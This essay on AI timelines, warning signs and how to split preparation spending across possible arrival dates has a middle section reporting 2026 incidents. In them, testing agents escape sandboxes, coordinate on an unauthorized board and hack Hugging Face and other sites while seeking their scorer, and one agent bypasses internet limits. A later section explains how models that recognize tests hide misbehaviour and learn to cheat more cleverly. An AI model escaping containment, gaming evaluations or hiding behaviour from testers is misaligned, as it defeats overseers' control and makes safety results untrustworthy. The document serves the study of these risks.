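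Some prominent sceptics now accept that a sudden change is possible. Narayanan, in his 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the "normal technology" view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's article, is undecided about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way.

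## Whether there would be warning signs in time to act

Someone who holds the "normal technology" view until a discontinuity arrives has to notice the discontinuity in time, and so does anyone else who puts preparation off. A plan to wait works only if four conditions hold:

1. A sign appears that superintelligence or its dangers are near.
2. People recognize it as a sign.
3. It comes early enough, at least one lead time before superintelligence.
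4. It changes what people do.

If each of the four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is only 41 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 66 per cent. A planner who wants to be 95 per cent sure that all four will hold needs to be almost 99 per cent sure of each.

| Condition | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
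| A sign appears | Possibly not, because AI just below the critical level does little | Yes, because weaker AI transforms the economy and causes accidents first | Yes, repeatedly |
| People recognize it | A few specialists, if anyone | Most people notice the change but disagree about where it leads | Yes, after enough repetition |
| It comes early enough | No, with days to a year left | Only for work that takes a few years | Yes, for nearly all work |
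| It changes what people do | Only where they have a plan ready | Partly, since many people earn money from AI by then | Probably, though the same interests have decades to grow |

Waiting is therefore reasonable for someone confident of a slow takeoff, but reckless for someone who expects a fast one. Most of the argument about warning signs concerns the gradual case, in which there would be many signs but little time to act on them.

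### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people will never agree that the time to act has come, whatever signs they see. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

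Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened. Each student glances at the others for their reactions and sees people trying to look calm. A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He thinks smoke under a door is a more reliable sign of fire, and can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real one. He expects AI to produce warning signs that people can always dispute, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

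He also doubts that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. People who can't yet see how to do something feel much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Those outside the leading project know even less, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know.

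A comment under the essay illustrates this with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up expects to need twenty rolls, and still expects to need twenty more just before the 1 appears. Similarly, a planner who gives AGI the same chance every year, with a median of 100 years, will still have a median of 100 years on the day before it arrives. This holds only if AGI depends on something like a single discovery. If it depends on many small advances, as Hanson thinks, forecasts should get shorter as those advances are made. Researchers' forecasts did get shorter between 2016 and 2024, which suggests that they were learning something about the date.

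At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60 per cent, and within months a new method reached about 70. Yudkowsky concluded that people who couldn't say what AI would be unable to do in two years had no basis for confidence about ten years. But the new result was still below the panellist's limit, and people who can't name a specific task may still know roughly how much work remains.

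Past milestones are easy to explain away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* cites a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of an event that could serve as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. They had not agreed on this, and people carried on as before when OpenAI announced its gold-level result in July 2025.

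Yudkowsky expected that in the last years before AGI, it might become acceptable to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years off, and that others would still disagree. He underestimated what people would be willing to say. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". But others still disagree, as Yudkowsky predicted.

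### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, who helped run the AI Impacts surveys, accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious in groups but denies that they need an alarm to overcome it (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm also ringing, a person who was alone got up to investigate, while one surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm sat and waited for instructions, then left promptly when a person in a vest told them to go.

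Outside the laboratory, she argues, concern usually builds up in steps. One person thinks they smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. She gives several cases in which people acted on a danger without a single event that convinced everyone:

- A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. After the American National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the idea in 1976, several countries banned them.
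- A small number of biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them until the end.
- During the Covid pandemic, people disagreed throughout about how careful to be, and many were very careful anyway.

These cases show that groups can act on ambiguous evidence, but not that they act fast enough. When people started to act on ozone, they could still repair most of the damage, and they could observe the chemicals in the atmosphere in the meantime. Grace concedes that the usual process of mounting evidence and discussion "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

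A dramatic event can help when gradual evidence has failed. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the American government set up the National Science Foundation after the Second World War but gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year, about a tenth of what its main advocate had proposed. This complacency lasted until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and even then a rear admiral dismissed the satellite. A warning sign about AI would be harder to respond to than Sputnik, because Americans in 1957 already had a rival to catch up with and a budget they could raise.

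Grace's most useful point for a planner is that fire alarms are something people create. People also write the rule that everyone must leave when one rings. Those who write such a rule long before an emergency don't look frightened, and those who obey it don't have to judge the danger for themselves. A government could do the same for AI by deciding now what it will do if a specified event occurs. That would help people recognize a warning sign and act on it, but it wouldn't make the sign come any earlier.

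### The last moment to change course

A sign also has to come before the point of no return, after which it is too late to change course. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, gives three ways it could pass unnoticed, well before AI takes control:

- A superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory. Nobody knows how to make it safe, competitors are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
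- Weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy in a slow takeoff. By the time people want to restrain them, too many businesses and voters depend on the profits.
- AI that is good only at persuasion leaves public debate so divided that no government can take the danger seriously.

The second case makes a slow takeoff less reassuring than it seems, because decades of warning don't help if opposition to acting grows faster than the evidence. Kokotajlo allows that influence may fade over several years, or may have begun to fade some time ago, so it may be impossible to date the point of no return even afterwards.

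The time a planner can actually use is therefore

usable time = (point of no return − date of the sign) − time to recognize it − time to agree on a response

Suppose a warning sign appears in 2030, the point of no return is 2037, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The sign comes ten years before superintelligence, but if people take three years to accept what it means and governments take two more to agree on a response, only two years remain to carry out that response.

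### The break-ins of 2026

An incident in July 2026 was a partial test of this. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored.

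Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of those tests took place in April, more than three months before the public learned of it.

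*Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, mentions a later break-in at an Australian government website and attempts on other government and university sites. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these were presumably far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

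These events fit Hanson's claim that most technologies go wrong on a small scale first. They also fit the usual definition of a warning shot. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a laboratory.

### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI acted first, pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The main pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect, because no company had formally agreed to anything. On 31 August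 Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry, including an open letter by employees of the leading companies. Mowshowitz discussed the letter in connection with what it would mean to "pace the frontier". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

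On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same phrase. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. One of his two reasons was how fast AI had progressed since the summer, and he added that progress would "still seem fast". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) shows that Meta had held back one of its own models.

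OpenAI paused again within two weeks. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to an agent in training that bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September. Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI later said that this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

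On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

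Google kept up its pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that autumn.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. He also proposed American laws based on five principles, which are listed in a Japanese report, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, submit to tests and audits, and admit independent evaluators. Regulators could block a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days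 before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

That waiting period is the closest thing in the plan to an alarm of the kind Grace describes. It starts automatically, so nobody has to announce that they are afraid. It would also set a lower limit on Ord's generation time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. If each round doubled the efficiency of AI software, six rounds would multiply it by 64. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own models, which by itself would allow 26 rounds a year and a gain of about 67 million times. Training now takes months, so the wait would matter mainly if the rounds became much shorter.

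OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. It suggested limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raising that limit as safety methods improved. By then there was reason for some scepticism about both companies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original training date or the new one, and that the company had listed its shares eleven days earlier. Its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something.

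Others thought the plan far too modest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

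### Which of the conditions held

A warning sign certainly appeared, but it is harder to say whether people recognized it, because the same events can also be read as ordinary security failures. The agents were being tested on hacking, the test environments were not fully sealed, and the agents kept hacking outside them. On this reading, engineers should build more secure test environments, and the break-ins provide little evidence about superintelligence.

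Christiano reads them very differently. In lectures from November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

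The two readings share most of the same facts but lead to different predictions. If the break-ins were ordinary failures, they should become rarer as companies close the gaps. If Christiano is right, more capable agents will keep finding new gaps. OpenAI's trouble in September came after it had tightened its controls, which is slight evidence for his view, but any security engineer would expect a few more lapses. So far the warning signs are open to dispute, as Yudkowsky said they would be.

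Nobody can yet tell whether the attack came early enough to serve as a warning. If AI can replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues think likely, the attack came at most a year and a half beforehand, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty-five years. If Hanson's date of 2150 is right, more than a century is left. The attack doesn't settle how near superintelligence is, which is what a planner waiting for a sign wants to know.

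The sign changed what people did, but not by much. Companies paused for weeks and moved staff. Anthropic transferred dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving over a hundred more. By early December the main commitments were still voluntary. Even the six-week delay is weak evidence of a response to the break-ins. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition limits how much any one company will do, even when it clearly recognizes a sign.

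### Tests that models outgrow

Planners might hope to get their warnings from measurements instead of accidents. METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

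To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. Once a model can do almost every task, testers can barely tell a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one. METR can write longer tasks, but somebody has to time skilled people doing them, which takes a month for a month-long task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent pace at about one doubling every four months. At that pace, if a new set of tasks took a year to prepare, horizons would grow eightfold in the meantime, from 16 hours to 128, or more than three working weeks. The measurement would therefore be least informative when progress was fastest, which is when planners most need it.

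### Models that recognize a test

Behaviour is even harder to measure than ability, because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently knew that something was scoring them, since they went looking for the scorer. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. Then

misbehaviour seen in tests = true rate of misbehaviour × share of tests it fails to recognize

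If a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested, never misbehaves when it does, and recognizes nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true rate of 10 per cent.

Training can make this worse. Suppose the company penalizes the bad behaviour it finds, and the figure drops to 0.5 per cent.

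| What the training changed | True rate | Share of tests unrecognized | What the testers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| The model misbehaves half as often | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| The model recognizes more tests | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

Testers can't distinguish between the last two rows using the results alone. Christiano reports that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Testers can make tests more realistic, watch models in ordinary use, or try to read their internal workings. Each of these helps, but it is unwise to wait for this warning sign because models can learn to hide it.

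### Learning the answers too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the most important questions about AI will stay open until it is too late to use the answers. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026), he puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and says that people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He chose the number to show that the basic disagreements about AI's future and safety are unresolved, and doesn't claim that it is precise. He would pause AI development now.

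According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He says these are very close to what AI companies deliberately train for, and that the newest models increasingly hide their thoughts. The attack on Hugging Face involved hacking and coordination. However, an AI with these skills may have no motive to use them against people, and motive is much harder to test than skill.

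In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving says that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, but that it could also take 10 to 20. He finds the companies' safety plans plausible, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. A method that controls such a model may fail on one that understands the method better than its designers do.

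His argument requires only that the decisive evidence arrive after the point of no return, not that the 50 per cent figure be right. Such late evidence is more likely for some questions than for others. The randomized trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose could probably measure within months how much AI speeds up AI research. But no such trial can show whether a superintelligence would accept human control until somebody has built one.

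## How to divide effort when the date is uncertain

Planners who can't count on decisive evidence have to act while experts still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. They can decide without knowing the date, by judging whether an early arrival is likely enough to justify the effort of preparing for it.

Suppose preparing now costs *c*, an unprepared world would lose *V*, and preparation would avert a share *q* of that loss. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives before people who wait would be ready. Preparing now prevents an average loss of *p* × *q* × *V*, so it pays if

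*p* > *c* / (*qV*)

With *c* = 1, *V* = 1,000 and *q* = 1 per cent, the threshold is 10 per cent, so a planner who is 85 per cent sure that superintelligence is far off should still prepare for an early date. If *c* is $1 billion, *V* is $1 trillion, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output, so this result doesn't assume that everyone would die.

The threshold depends heavily on how much early work achieves:

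| Share of the loss that preparation averts (*q*) | Preparing pays if the chance of an early date is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100%, so never |

Hanson doubts *q*, the share of the loss that early work would avert. In a recent post, *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he also disputes *p*, the chance of an early date. He questions Anthropic's reported doubling of pace and argues that even real gains in mathematics and coding might do little for most other jobs. If he is right that early work averts a thousandth of the loss or less, waiting makes sense even for someone who accepts the most alarming forecasts. If early work averts a tenth, a 1 per cent chance of an early date is enough to justify starting now, and few sceptics claim to be 99 per cent sure that the date isn't early.

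Nobody has good figures for *q*. Szilard's failures suggest that it is low for early action against a specific danger, but they are weak evidence about training people or building institutions. *q* also falls as more people join, because the first ten researchers on a neglected question probably achieve more than ten who join a thousand others. Planners should therefore apply the rule to each increase in spending. The rule might justify Hanson's ten to a hundred people even if it didn't justify a field of ten thousand.

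### When the loss is astronomically large

Some people put *V* at far more than a thousand times the cost, because human extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. If *V* is a trillion times the cost, preparation that averts only a billionth of the loss is worthwhile whenever the chance of an early date is above 0.1 per cent. Almost any project would pass, so the rule would no longer help anyone choose. A huge *V* also magnifies mistakes. A project that made the loss a billionth more likely would look disastrous, and nobody can tell whether an effect that small is a benefit or a harm.

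The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), arguing that high estimates of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or development) tend to weaken the case for reducing it. A simplified calculation shows why. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about five centuries, so surviving this one gains about five more, not millions of years. At a risk of 1 per cent, it gains about a hundred. The higher risk leaves more to avert, but the shorter future cancels this out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. An enormous *V* is justified only if the risk falls steeply later, as it might if superintelligence is a danger humanity has to get through only once.

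Planners can avoid much of this problem by comparing projects with each other. If two projects protect against the same loss, *V* cancels out, and the better project is the one with the higher *p* × *q* per dollar. Choosing between preparing for early and distant dates is largely a comparison of this kind.

### Research now or researchers later

The best time to do a piece of work depends on the kind of work, as Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). In his example, someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because the shape of a danger is harder to see the further away it is. He thought specific research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth of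 the same research done later.

Other work is more valuable when done early. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later, although growth slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. Correcting a mistaken strategy also helps more when done sooner, and people who learn skills early in their careers have longer to use them.

Some research has to go through many stages in order, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure how much this matters, but *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* includes an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the planes in half with a huge circular saw, where the other side's spy planes could see. Ord thinks people have such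 ideas only after working on a problem for quite a long time.

In 2014 he recommended spending the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and recruitment, and the decades after that on specific research. He relied on an expert survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, so even on that forecast, specific research should now be a larger share of the work.

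### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for AI that would arrive within 20 years with work for AI that would arrive in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period much more likely. He argued that this might not settle which work to prioritize, because many people would have a chance to work on the later problem, while only those already alive could work on the early one.

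His calculation starts from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of making AI safe. The problem might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the answer, going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The chance rises with the logarithm of the total work, so one more year of work adds an amount proportional to 1/(total work). This gives

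value of work for early AI / value of work for later AI = *P* × *N* × *R*

- *P* is the probability of early AI divided by the probability of later AI.
- *N* is how useful today's work is for early AI compared with later AI.
- *R* is the total work that later AI will receive divided by the total for early AI.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each of these. Their medians were 0.22 for *P*, 1.5 for *N* and 10 for *R*, and 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

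That model leaves out growth. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so anyone who adds 1 per cent to a field today leaves it 1 per cent larger permanently. A small field is easier to enlarge by 1 per cent, so the result depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much as early AI. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

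The inputs were very uncertain. Estimates of *P* ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, *N* from 0.5 to 3, and *R* from 1.4 to 30, so their product ranges from 0.12 to 153. Cotton-Barratt's most secure conclusion is that neither problem deserves all the effort.

Forecasts have changed since then. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the 2024 survey of AI researchers implies a *P* of about 1.6 on its question about tasks and 0.56 on its question about occupations. If the other medians still held, both models would favour early AI, the first by a factor of 8 to 23 and the second by 1.7 to 4.7. But those medians may be out of date, because many people now work on early AI. If early AI has received three times as much work as later AI, instead of a third as much, the second model favours later AI again, by a factor of about two to five.

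### Planning for a spread of dates

The ideal balance therefore depends on what everyone else is doing. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues for a mix of urgent and long-term work. He thinks planners should spread their estimates over a broad range of dates rather than adopt short or long timelines. In the version that Forethought published, his median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years and about a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century. By "transformative" he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is fast enough at research to double the rate of scientific progress.

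A single forecast date can leave out a wide range of uncertainty, even when it comes from someone known for early dates. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Both have since moved their central forecasts earlier.

Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the plausible range to a mayor whose town lies beside a volcano. Experts say the volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but the mayor carries on as usual because the experts also consider it plausible that it won't erupt. Someone certain that AI will arrive in 2028 would make the same mistake in the other direction by never starting a project that takes ten years.

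Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he later ruled out another book for the same reason. He now thinks this was probably wrong. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best project needs five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

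A commenter on the forum disagrees, giving a 50 per cent chance that AI will take over all AI research within five years, which would halve the value of Ord's book. The commenter thinks most people should concentrate on early dates. If AI comes early, the world will resemble today's, so people can aim their work better. Work for early dates also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work for late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes a related point about climate change. If climate change does severe damage within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than the gradual build-up of emissions, so people need to prepare differently for the next decade than for later. Similarly, if superintelligence comes in 2028, it will probably come from today's companies and methods, whereas by 2035 even the leading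 companies may be different.

Ord accepted some of this in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, agreeing that work for early dates is more concrete and more neglected. But he thinks that while governments and most academics do too little about early dates, people who already specialize in AI risk may do too little about late ones.

The strongest reason to favour distant dates is that preparing for early ones may be hopeless. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If no plan would work, *q* is close to zero however high *p* is. One response is to prepare for later dates, when work can still succeed. A second commenter on the forum prefers another response, which is to put less effort into making AI safe and more into slowing it down, since delay turns an early date into a later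 one.

### Three dates and one budget

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. A foundation has $100 million and thinks AGI will arrive in 10, 40 or 100 years. It can divide the money between three uses:

- Quick measures, such as better security at AI companies and tests of present systems, help only if AGI arrives in 10 years.
- Slow investments, such as training researchers and negotiating treaties, mature in time for the 40-year date and have lost their value by the 100-year date.
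- Savings stay in the bank for sixty years, and the foundation then spends them on the 100-year date.

Other people will work on each date as well. Matching their work would cost the foundation $10 million today for the 10-year date, $40 million for the 40-year date and $50 million for the 100-year date. The chance of success at each date rises with the logarithm of the total work, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The best split then makes the total work for each date proportional to that date's probability. The total is $200 million, including other people's work, so in millions of dollars

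spending on a date = 200 × its probability − other people's work on it

If the answer is negative, the foundation spends nothing on that date and repeats the calculation for the remaining ones.

| Probability of AGI in 10, 40 and 100 years | Quick measures | Slow investments | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $90m | $10m | $0 |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | $60m | $30m | $10m |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $10m | $20m | $70m |
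| 5%, 20%, 75% | $0 | $0 | $100m |

The top row is the closest to current forecasts. In the next row, the three dates are almost equally likely, but the foundation spends six times as much on quick measures as it saves, because other people will do so little to prepare for the early date. In the third row, it still puts $10 million into quick measures, although it thinks AGI is probably a century away. It stops funding them only when the chance of AGI in ten years falls to 5 per cent.

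The case for spending on the early date is much weaker if that work is unlikely to succeed. Suppose each doubling of work raises the chance of success only a third as much for the 10-year date as for the others. In the top row, the foundation would then split its money equally between quick measures and slow investments.

These figures are for a fast takeoff, in which any money unspent when AGI appears is useless. In a longer takeoff, the foundation could still spend its savings after AGI arrived. The next table shows what happens if each dollar saved buys 25 or 50 cents' worth of useful work at the 10-year and 40-year dates. Each cell lists the amounts for quick measures, slow investments and saving, in millions of dollars.

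| Probability of AGI in 10, 40 and 100 years | Savings come too late | 25 cents per dollar | 50 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 90 / 10 / 0 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 55 / 0 / 45 |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 60 / 30 / 10 | 37.5 / 7.5 / 55 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 10 / 20 / 70 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

If the takeoff were slow enough for savings to keep their full value, saving would be best in every row, because the foundation could spend the same money whenever AGI arrived. But the foundation has to choose before it knows how long the takeoff will last. If it saves everything and AGI arrives in ten years with a fast takeoff, it will have made no preparations.

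Saving also has risks that the example leaves out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It estimates that funding in effective altruism, a movement that finances much of this work, grew by about 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. It names the FTX Foundation among the important funders, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022. A project postponed until FTX's money had grown further would have lost that funding.

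### How takeoff speed changes the work itself

Takeoff speed affects what people should work on as well as when. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* that in a fast takeoff, the danger of AI seizing control never becomes much more obvious than it is now. Most companies would then see little reason to work on it, so the few people who already worry about it would have to solve the technical problem themselves.

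In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems cause related problems before superintelligence arrives. Companies will work on those problems because they want their products to behave as intended. People who worry about superintelligence should therefore predict what companies will neglect, and work on that.

Shlegeris once thought that only safety researchers would pursue using AI to help people judge another AI's answers. He now expects companies to try simple versions as a matter of course, so the useful work is to find out where such methods stop being reliable. Someone choosing a research project in a gradual takeoff therefore has to forecast what other people will notice, and when. Companies' response to the break-ins of 2026 fits this picture fairly well, since they moved engineers to security without much prompting.

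William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that even if safety research keeps pace, people can't leave all the remaining preparation to AI, because some problems will arrive before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust. They think AI that can replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course.

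Several of the proposed preparations concern who will hold power. Democratic countries could spread data centres and chip production among themselves, so that no single government or company controls them all. Voters and shareholders could try to put responsible people in charge before decisions become urgent. A failure here would be hard to undo with later AI, because whoever controls that AI may not want to undo it.

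Other proposals would help governments use good advice. Officials could remove rules that needlessly prevent them from using advanced AI, and developers could build and test AI tools for negotiation and forecasting. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start designing law for questions that hardly exist yet, such as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. This legal work is the easiest to postpone if AGI is a century away, since lawyers will know much more about digital minds by then. Limits on concentrated power would be useful whenever AGI arrives.

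### What acting too early costs

Preparation for an early date may turn out to be unnecessary. Cotton-Barratt notes that even if a 1 per cent chance of early AI justifies the work, in most of the 99 cases out of 100 where AI does not come early, people will later think the chance had been close to zero. That makes it hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on the work. A student commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Broad Timelines* observes that people can throw away a career for this cause only once, so they need to do it at the right time.

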